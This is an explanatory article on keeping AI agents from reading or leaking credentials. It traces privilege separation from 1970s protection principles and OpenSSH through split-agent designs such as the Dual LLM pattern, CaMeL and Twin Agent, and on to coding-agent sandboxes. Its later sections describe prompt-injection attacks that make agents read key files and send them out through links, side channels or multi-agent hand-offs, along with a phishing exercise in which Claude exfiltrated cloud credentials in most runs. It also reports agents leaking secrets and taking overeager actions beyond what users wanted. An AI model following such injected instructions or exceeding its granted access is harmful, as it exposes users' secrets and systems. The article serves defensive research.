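# Keeping AI Agents Away from Secrets: Privilege Separation, Lateral-Movement Tests and Secret Scanning

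## Secrets, privileges and the idea of splitting a program (1975 to 2022)

Credential isolation is the practice of letting a program use a password, key or token without letting the program read it. It matters for AI agents because they run code and call outside services on a user's behalf, and an agent that can read a key can also paste it into a public web page or use it for something nobody asked for. Other defences developed alongside it include sandboxes that limit where an agent's code can connect, tests of whether an agent can get from its own machine to others, and scanners that search logs for stray keys. The ideas behind these defences come from operating-system research of the 1970s and 1980s and from OpenSSH, a remote-login program that its developers split in the early 2000s so that the part facing the internet no longer held the keys.

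### Agents and the secrets they use

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own work and tool use instead of following a fixed script. In its example, an agent files receipts from a business trip by transcribing the photos, picking out amounts and vendors, and submitting each expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, the agent may offer to look up the expense policy on a shared drive before trying again, a step no programmer wrote in advance.

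A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, supplies the model's context, carries out the tool calls the model writes (a search, a shell command, a request to the expense system) and returns the results. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word broadly, for the software and configuration through which a model receives context and produces effects outside itself. Anthropic uses it more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model works under. The broad sense suits a discussion of secrets better because the harness opens the connection to the expense system, so the model doesn't need to see the password.

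That password is a secret, or credential, meaning a value that proves identity or grants access. Many web services exchange the password at login for a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, specifies that any party holding a token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. In its sample exchange, a server issues a token that lasts 3,600 seconds. For that hour, a thief who copies the token has the same access as the program that received it. The standard also advises against putting tokens in web addresses, since servers are very likely to log the addresses.

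An agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment such as a container or virtual machine. A coding agent might be allowed to run a project's tests there but not to open files in the user's home directory. Privilege escalation means gaining more access than was granted, for example when code running as an ordinary user exploits a bug to become administrator. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also counts gaining access to an ordinary-looking account that can reach one specific system, so escalation doesn't have to give full control of a machine.

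Lateral movement means going from one compromised system to others. For example, an intruder on a test server might find a password in a configuration file and use it to log in to the company database. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that intruders who use legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be harder to spot than those who install their own. Cloud machines have another source of credentials that is easy to overlook, the metadata service. This is an internal address that can give temporary credentials to software on the machine. A script on a rented server can request the address and receive a key to the company's file storage without giving a password. A sandbox that hides every file but leaves that address reachable may still let the software inside it get into other systems.

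### The rules of 1975

The two rules that later designs rely on most come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Saltzer had published five design principles in a 1974 article, drawn from his work on Multics, an early multi-user computer system. The tutorial, which lists eight principles, expanded that article, as Smith recounts in *Security Design Principles* (2012).

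Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the privileges its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs an auditor has to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Under this rule, the expense agent could submit claims but not approve them.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A bearer token fits this rule badly. Although the service checks the token at each request, the token is in effect a remembered decision and carries no evidence of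 who is presenting it.

They also saw that a list of current permissions can mislead. To find out whether a user named O'Hara can access a file, one has to check whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. An agent that cannot read a key file but can edit its permissions can, in effect, read the key.

The same tutorial describes a forerunner of the split program, the "protected subsystem". It keeps a set of procedures and their data in a compartment, and outside programs can't access the data directly, only call the procedures at designated entry points. The core of an operating system works this way. A user program can hand control to it only at a planned place, and only the core can change which memory each program may reach. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered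 the principles as warnings, with each violation a reason to examine the design more closely.

### The confused deputy

A program can do damage without exceeding its permissions. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

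Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could reject files in other directories, but users had good reason to name such files. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the operators gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

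Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who installed it, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as unforgeable tickets that prove the presenter's right to a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

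Hardy's story matters for secrets because the user never obtained the compiler's authority but still directed how the compiler used it. Hiding a credential from an attacker is therefore at most half of the job. The defender must also ensure that the program holding the credential doesn't use it on the attacker's behalf.

### How OpenSSH split itself in two

OpenSSH lets people log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Its server needs a private host key to prove the computer's identity to users, and it needs administrator rights to check passwords and open terminals. In the original design, one process did all of this and also parsed data from the network, so a single exploitable parsing error could give an attacker full control of the machine.

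*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes the redesign, called privilege separation. For each incoming connection, the server now runs two processes. A privileged process, the monitor, keeps the host key and administrator rights. It starts an unprivileged child, which gives up its rights, switches to an otherwise unused user identity and confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files. The child handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request over a private channel, and the monitor checks the request, carries it out and returns the result.

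The host key is the clearest example of this arrangement. At the start of a connection, the server must prove its identity by signing a hash, a short digest of everything the two sides have exchanged so far. The child has the hash but not the key, so it passes the hash to the monitor, which returns a signature. Provos and colleagues made this a general rule for the channel, which should allow requests for a signature but none that export the private signing key.

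The monitor is also a finite-state machine, meaning that it tracks which stage the login has reached and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage.

| Stage | What the child may request | What stays with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Suitable numbers for the exchange, once; a signature on the hash, once | The private host key |
| User name | Whether the name is valid, once | The password database |
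| Authentication | Whether a password or a user's signature is correct | The decision to admit the user |
| After login | Signatures when the connection renews its keys; a terminal | The host key and administrator rights |

If the child sends a request that its stage does not permit, the monitor terminates. After a successful login, the child hands over its state and exits, and the monitor starts a new child with only the logged-in user's rights.

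Provos and colleagues counted about 68% of the code (17,589 lines, including outside libraries) as running without privileges after the split, and 32% as running with them. They inferred that two thirds of future programming errors would not lead to privilege escalation. This assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, and they called it a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Their case histories are stronger evidence. They concluded that the split would have contained each of five known flaws, some of which were unknown when they built it. One was in zlib, an outside compression library that an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have covered. The split required changing only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it did not significantly slow logins or file transfers. OpenSSH's developers turned the separation on by default, and later documentation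 describes it as mandatory.

### Using a key and possessing it

Suppose an attacker finds an error in the network-facing code and takes complete control of the child before anyone has logged in. She can make any system call the child could make, but she cannot read the host key, because it is in another process's memory and the operating system keeps the two apart. She also cannot interfere with the children that serve other connections, and she has no files to read or alter.

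An attacker who hijacks the child can still send the monitor any request the child was allowed to send, including one for a signature. Provos and colleagues leave misuse of that signature out of their security analysis. The monitor signs a hash that the child supplies, and a hijacked child might supply a different one, but the design suggests that at worst the attacker gets proof of the server's identity that works for a single exchange. The monitor can also count signatures and refuse to make more. With a copy of the key, she could produce as many such proofs as she wanted, from any computer and outside the monitor's control, until the administrators replaced the key, even if they had already fixed the original flaw.

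The OpenSSH split keeps the unprivileged process from possessing the key but still lets it use the key through a narrow channel to the monitor, which limits what it can have signed and when. A monitor that signed anything at any time would keep the key just as secret but protect much less. Provos and colleagues also urged careful auditing of the channel, since an attacker can send malformed requests in the hope of finding an error in the monitor.

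They also conceded that the split cannot stop a hijacked child from opening local network connections and abusing the trust that other machines place in its address. This gap matters for lateral movement, and they recommended an additional tool to restrict the child's system calls. Keeping the key out of reach and limiting where the process can connect are separate jobs, and a system may do only one of them.

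Bearer tokens make the split harder to arrange. The trusted part of a program can keep a signing key and return only signatures to the untrusted part. But a bearer token can only be used by sending it with the request, so to keep it secret, the trusted part has to add the token and send the request itself, as the credential brokers of 2026 do.

### Why agents strain the scheme

The OpenSSH design works because its developers knew beforehand what the unprivileged part would need. The login protocol fixes the order of events, so they could list the permitted requests in a short table. No such table exists for an agent, because what it needs depends on the task the user gives it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-management service, to say that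 the work is done. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would forbid everything else in the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change when the agent's context already contains text from strangers. Clearing the context and working out a new policy would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

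Complete mediation is also harder, because an action has to be checked at a point where its meaning is recognisable. Some browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a rule about clicks captures very little about what a click will do.

A deeper problem is that the split relied on separating the code that reads untrusted input from the code that decides how to use privileges. In an agent, the same model reads the web page or email and composes the next action. An attacker needed a programming error to take over OpenSSH's child process, but may only need to write a sentence where an agent will read it to redirect the agent. Text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction has been called prompt injection since 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National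 Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the usual defence against injection attacks is unavailable. Database programmers can mark input as data so that the database never executes it, but a language model has no such division because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

David C therefore describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The operators of Hardy's compiler could in principle withdraw the permission it misused or attach it to the right file, but no setting makes a model reliably distinguish its user's wishes from a stranger's. Training makes this confusion less likely, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a guard which correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can keep trying to find them.

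The old split is still useful, because a monitor that holds the key will keep it whatever the model has read. But the split doesn't guarantee that the key is used properly, since a request from a misled agent can look exactly like a request from a sound one. David C advises relying mainly on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from a public exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would make an assistant lose access to its owner's mailbox when it opened the first email from a stranger, which is one reason some designers went on to split the model's work itself in two.

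## Agents that held their users' keys, and splitting the agent in two (2023 to 2026)

An operating system mostly bases a program's permissions on which user started it. When a developer starts a coding agent from her terminal, the agent runs under her account, so it can open any file she can, including the one where her cloud provider's command-line tool stores her login. It also inherits her environment variables, the named settings that the terminal passes to every program it starts, and developers often keep API keys there. An agent that controls her own browser works inside her logged-in sessions. This was convenient for early agents because nobody had to set up accounts or permissions for them.

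A text editor has the same access, but few people worry about it because the editor's code fixes what it does with that access. Prompt injection can change what an agent does. Anyone who can put text in a web page, email or bug report that the agent will open can try to make it read the key file and send the contents away. Christodorescu and colleagues include secret leaks from the coding agent Devin among 11 case studies of real attacks. They say those leaks happened because the agent had more access than its task needed and nothing controlled where the information went.

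Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described an email assistant that receives an injected instruction to search the mailbox for password-reset messages and post the results to an attacker's server. Removing the assistant's web access doesn't prevent the theft, because the assistant can still put the stolen text in the address of a link it shows the user, or of an image that loads without a click. Willison proposed permitting only links and images that point to approved destinations. The best available protection against harmful actions was to ask the user to approve each one, but he expected people to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

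### One model that reads and one that acts

Willison proposed splitting the assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads text from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. The designer assumes it may turn hostile at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores the results.

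Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise her latest email and forward the summary to her colleague Priya.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller looks up the stored email, puts its text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
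4. The privileged model writes an action that sends VAR2 to Priya. The controller replaces the name with the stored summary and sends the message.

Willison's own example ends with the controller showing the summary to the user; the final forwarding step is an addition. The privileged model can choose where VAR1 and VAR2 go but can't see their contents. Only the controller opens them, and it doesn't follow any instructions they contain.

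If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only write text, and that text never reaches the model that has the tools. In OpenSSH, a hijacked child process could still request a signature from the monitor, whereas the quarantined model can only fill in values that the privileged model requested. Priya might still receive a strange summary that tells her to paste something into a website, and Willison acknowledged that the pattern doesn't protect people from persuasive text.

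Willison made one exception, allowing the quarantined model to pass on a choice from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) extends this to a small set of restricted data types but still bars free text. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it would be harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat its protection.

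The pattern also had a gap he had not seen. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps and has the quarantined model extract the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the controller then sends the document there. The user wanted all of these steps, but the document goes to the wrong person. As with Hardy's compiler, a program uses its owner's authority on a target that somebody else picked.

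### CaMeL: a fixed plan and rules for the data

Researchers at Google DeepMind described this gap in 2025 and published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to close it. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A custom interpreter then runs the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data can affect which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

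A fixed plan alone would still send Bob's document to the attacker, so the interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities in CaMeL, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. *Sources* record where a value came from, and *readers* record who may see it, so a calendar event might list the user and the people she invited. The interpreter also tracks which values came from which others. Before each tool call, a small Python function called a policy checks the tags on the call's arguments and allows or denies the call. One policy lets an agent change a bank password only if the new password came from the user. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so the policy can stop the message or have the user confirm it.

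The split also improves privacy. The privileged model receives only the user's request, so the company that hosts it never gets the emails and files that the tools return. A smaller quarantined model could process those on the user's own machine.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, travel and banking tasks with 629 attack cases. They also wrote that prompt injection remained unsolved, because users must write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the original task-completion rate as 67%, but cite an unrelated paper for it. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, put the original figure at about 35% for the set-up they reran. Different underlying models may explain the gap. Several groups have since run CaMeL themselves, including the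 developers of *SecureClaw* (2026), a competing defence.

| Rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo | Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | Released code, adapted to the benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 attempts per plan instead of 10 | 0.0% | 30.9% (61.9% with no defence) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, no attacks | Not tested | 49 of 97 |

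The security result has held up, but CaMeL fails to complete many tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues' run gives some idea of why. They compared CaMeL with their extension of it, which checks the plan before any tool runs. In 22 of the 97 tasks, both systems ran the plan but it didn't do what the user wanted. In another 17, both blocked the plan under the security policies. A better planning model should reduce the 22 failures, and since Flash and Haiku are the cheaper models in their makers' ranges, these figures probably understate what CaMeL could do with a leading model of 2026. The blocked plans are harder to fix because they depend on the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the policies on halved CaMeL's completion rate on the banking tasks.

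### Where the tracking stops

Garby and colleagues also found two ways for a secret to get past CaMeL's tags. One involves a variable that stays the same. When a branch of the program depends on a secret, CaMeL tags the variables that the branch changes. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the branch doesn't run and CaMeL still treats the variable as public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

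The other leak is outside the interpreter, in an ordinary loop that runs it again after a failure. CaMeL doesn't track the information that reaches this loop. A secret can determine whether a policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Tallam and Miller had warned of similar side channels, such as a loop whose number of web requests equals a secret number.

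Tracking that covers the whole program, including the code around the interpreter, would have worked in both cases. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents on this principle and gave a computer-checked proof of a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing the secret inputs cannot change the likelihood of any public output, leaving aside whether the program finishes. On the banking tasks, their agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without its policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

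Tracking can also fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator assigned their tasks. All three ran CaMeL with its data policies switched off. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator handled the database text as untrusted but then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

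The repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the tags on the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately and 0.0% with the repaired protocol. The repair reduced task completion, but only modestly for the strongest of the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

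### Twin Agent: letting a short hint through

A fixed plan works best when the user's request contains enough information to write one. Fixing a bug usually doesn't fit this description, because a programmer reads the report, tries something, looks at the error and changes her mind. Hu and colleagues made this their main objection to strict separation in July 2026, and they stated it formally. At step t, an agent has trusted text T (the system prompt and the user's task), untrusted text U (web pages, bug reports) and a history Iₜ of its reasoning and actions so far. An undefended agent chooses its next action from all three:

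Aₜ = π(T, U, Iₜ)

Here π stands for the model's way of choosing. Prompt injection is possible because U is among the inputs. Strict separation removes U from the inputs of the agent that can act, and a plan-first design such as CaMeL writes its plan before there is any history either:

strict separation: Aₜ = π(T, ∅, Iₜ)

plan first: P = π(T, ∅, ∅)

In the plan-first case nothing the agent discovers along the way can reach the plan, unless the designers add some way to revise it.

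Twin Agent puts something small where U used to be. An Explore Agent reads everything, including the history of its partner, but its actions have no effect. It writes a hint Hₜ of at most b characters. A Safe Agent, which can act, sees the hint and never the untrusted text:

Hₜ = π(T, U, Iₜ), with length at most b

Aₜ = π(T, Hₜ, Iₜ)

The ideal hint would make the Safe Agent act as the undefended agent would have acted. Hu and colleagues prompt the Explore Agent to pass on only what the Safe Agent is missing for its next step, rather than calculating the ideal hint. This takes much less text than a summary of the whole bug report. Their security argument rests on the observation that attacks that still work against recent models tend to be long. They also use a detector to screen each hint for injected instructions and remind the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted.

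They planted instructions in 232 bug reports from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and tested the design on those reports and on two benchmarks of tool-using agents. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Benchmark and model | No defence | Earlier split design | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with planted instructions, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% / 97.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% (no communication) | 62.5% / 0.0% |
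| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% / 41.5% | 30.9% / 0.0% (CaMeL) | 62.9% / 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% / 10.0% | Not run | 95.0% / 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% / 26.7% | Not run | 93.3% / 3.3% |

The 0.0% completion rate on SWE-bench is weaker evidence for the objection than it looks, because the acting agent in that baseline received nothing from the agent that had read the bug report. It had to fix the bug without a description of it. Hu and colleagues did not run CaMeL on SWE-bench. On AgentDojo, completion of the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a loss that the average doesn't show.

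Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design, using their knowledge of how it works. A planted instruction made the Explore Agent copy a prepared message into its hint in every trial, so an attacker can fully control that agent. Malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those 57 (4.7% of all tasks) the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers ran those 11 tasks again five times each, which suggests that the original successes were partly luck. But an attacker who can file many bug reports can keep trying, and the researchers accept that any success rate above zero is a security failure.

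The length limit lets a designer trade usefulness against safety. In Hu and colleagues' tests, longer hints helped the agent finish more tasks but also gave attacks more opportunity. With a 100-character limit, the design cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. It lacks CaMeL's formal guarantee but completes far more tasks.

### Separating the duties around an action

An agent can also do harm when everything it read was trustworthy, for example by deleting the wrong file on its own initiative. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) therefore focuses on what happens after an agent proposes an action. Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that the person who requests a payment may not also approve it. In Jing's design, a planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor carries out approved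 actions, and an auditor later reviews the records.

An agent can submit its request as a typed record with an operation from a fixed list and full file paths. The gate then doesn't have to interpret shell commands, where the same deletion can be written in dozens of ways. An approval covers the exact bytes that will run, and it works only once. Jing added both conditions after tests had failed. At first an approval covered only the description of the action, and in two of seven tests a script that changed after approval deleted its target. A later version let an agent reuse an old approval.

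Jing's benchmark has 313 cases. Its main measure is the share of 117 disguised dangerous commands that get through, on the pessimistic assumption that humans approve every request. With no controls, 98.3% got through. A gate that checks the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox around them reduced it to 7.7%. Jing also gave a sample of the same cases to three commercial models instructed to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Between 90% and 100% of the disguised commands got through, although this includes cases where the model asked for confirmation.

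The finished system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did. The sandbox also provided much of the protection. Jing ran 88 of the attack commands with and without the sandbox, which stopped 45 that otherwise ran.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran commands against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, nearly the same rate, but the model had predicted none of those five. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area because the sandbox did not restrict deletions on a different disk volume. The work comes from one researcher using one Windows machine, so the order of the steps is more informative than the exact percentages.

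### Keys that the agent's code can still read

These designs limit what a stranger's text can make an agent do, but keys that were readable without them are still readable. Jing's sandbox restricts writing and deleting but allows commands that only read. Twin Agent's Safe Agent runs shell commands, and their output goes into a context that both agents see, so if a test run prints an API key, the agent that reads strangers' bug reports sees it too. CaMeL can tag a key and restrict who can read it, but only while the key passes through its interpreter. If a step of the plan starts a script, the script can open the key file directly, without the interpreter checking any tags. Keys can also be exposed without an attacker, for example when an agent prints its environment variables while debugging and copies every key in them into its transcript.

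Some designs reduce what the agent holds. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it starts a temporary agent that receives only the data the task needs and shuts down when the task ends. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon, applies separation of duties to data, so that no process that can read private data may also send it. A step that has access to private source code runs without a network connection, and so does every later step of the same plan.

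An API key doesn't fit that rule because, like any bearer token, it must be sent with the request. If the agent's own code sends the request, rather than a credential broker outside the sandbox, the agent can read the key.

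## Sandboxes and lists of allowed destinations (2025 to mid-2026)

At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic considered this safeguard workable because most users were developers, who could judge what a command would do. Within weeks it noticed approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to permission prompts after seeing many of them, much as Willison had predicted in 2023. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users had approved about 93% of the prompts.

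That figure comes from Anthropic's own usage data and doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive. A careful user would also approve most requests, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably harmless. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but interrupted it more often while it worked. They watched for trouble instead of checking each step, and watching gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups. Still, a 93% approval rate makes Jing's pessimistic assumption that humans approve every request look less extreme.

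One alternative is to have another model approve actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each risky action in the user's place. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted. The other alternative is to let the agent work freely inside a boundary that the operating system enforces. Anthropic added such a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. According to the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure is also self-reported, and it does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

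The sandbox limits both file access and network connections, because each limit depends on the other. An agent with unlimited network access could read a login key and send it to an outside server. An agent that could write to any file could change a program that runs outside the sandbox and use it to reach the network. The sandbox sends all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an egress allowlist. This list contains the outside addresses the agent's code may contact.

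### Three strengths of isolation

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. Claude Code runs commands in a process sandbox on the user's own machine. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container on a server. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a full virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| Isolation | What the agent's code can read | Where the user's credentials are | What remains if the code becomes administrator inside |
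|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Claude Code) | By default, nearly the whole computer | In their usual files and environment variables, readable unless the user lists them | No separate barrier, because the same kernel runs the sandbox and everything else |
| Server container (claude.ai) | The files of one session | On the user's machine, out of reach | The filter between the container and the server's kernel, and the defences of the surrounding network |
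| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder | In the keychain of the user's main system | Two of six main mechanisms, which work outside the VM's kernel |

The process sandbox is the lightest of these. It uses operating system features (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) to restrict a shell command and every program the command starts. Claude Code and its built-in tool for reading files run outside the sandbox, where a privileged process decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a click by a tired user can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. Exceptions can also undo the boundary. For example, letting sandboxed commands talk to Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively gives them access to the whole machine.

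For claude.ai, Anthropic runs code in gVisor, a sandbox that handles most of the code's operating system requests itself instead of passing them to the server's kernel, the core that controls the hardware. The files disappear when the session ends. Since the code never runs on the user's computer, Anthropic's main concern is stopping it from reaching other customers' sessions or the company's own servers.

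OpenAI also uses containers for the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, and splits each job into two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This works well for a password needed only to download a private library, but not for a secret the agent needs while it works. For its web version of Claude Code, Anthropic instead put the credentials for git, the version-control program, in a proxy outside the sandbox. This proxy was an early form of credential broker.

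A VM gives more protection against an agent that becomes administrator, because the VM has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the VM. Cowork also gives the VM a limited token for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. Anthropic chose this design because it couldn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. At first the whole agent ran inside the VM, so Cowork was unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop out, leaving only the code that the agent executes in the VM. It also moved out local tool servers, the programs that connect an agent to things such as databases.

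Anthropic judged that moving the main loop had little effect on security, since the VM still limits what the code can reach. The tool servers are a larger exception because they run like any other software the user has installed, and administrators have to decide which to permit.

Most of these details come from Anthropic, which built the products. Willison (2026) had often complained that sandbox makers document their products too thinly for anyone to know how far to trust them, and he welcomed Anthropic's account as an exception. A detailed description makes outside testing easier but can't replace it.

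### What two coding agents do by default

As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. Once on, it lets commands write only in the project and a few other directories. Its list of allowed domains starts empty, and in normal use the user has to approve each new one. Commands can still read credential files because Claude Code has no built-in list of files to protect. Users have to name each file or environment variable they want to hide. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also ask to run it again outside. Administrators can forbid both ways of running commands outside the sandbox.

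Codex had stricter defaults in June 2026. On the user's machine, its sandbox was on, and commands could not access the network or write outside the workspace and temporary directories. Even in the workspace, the directories that hold version history and Codex's own settings were read-only. OpenAI describes a setting that makes chosen files, such as local secrets, unreadable, so the user again has to decide which keys to hide.

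Codex restricts network access by default, but a user who turns on network access gets it without restrictions unless she also turns on a separate proxy that applies an allowlist. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, its policy instead permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

An approved domain name can still lead to an internal address, such as a cloud machine's metadata service, because whoever controls the name chooses the address it points to. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused approved names that lead only to internal addresses. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the name gave. The Codex proxy blocks local and private addresses by default, but OpenAI warns that an attacker may still get around the check by changing the address after the proxy has looked it up.

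### The phishing exercise of February 2026

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file that held the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic reports that when the team ran the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of the runs.

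The team repeated a single prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds. It still contrasts sharply with Anthropic's figures for ordinary prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and about 5 to 6% with 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user intends. In the exercise the user had pasted the instructions herself, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

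Whatever the model believed, a file limit could have kept the credentials file out of reach, and a network limit could have blocked the outgoing message. Claude Code's sandbox provides only part of this protection by default. The file stays readable unless someone lists it as blocked. The proxy would have held the connection to the unfamiliar address, but in an ordinary session it would then have asked the employee to approve it, and she had just been persuaded to run the prompt. A setting that refuses every unlisted destination without asking would have blocked the message. If the person under attack can approve exceptions, the defence again depends on her attention.

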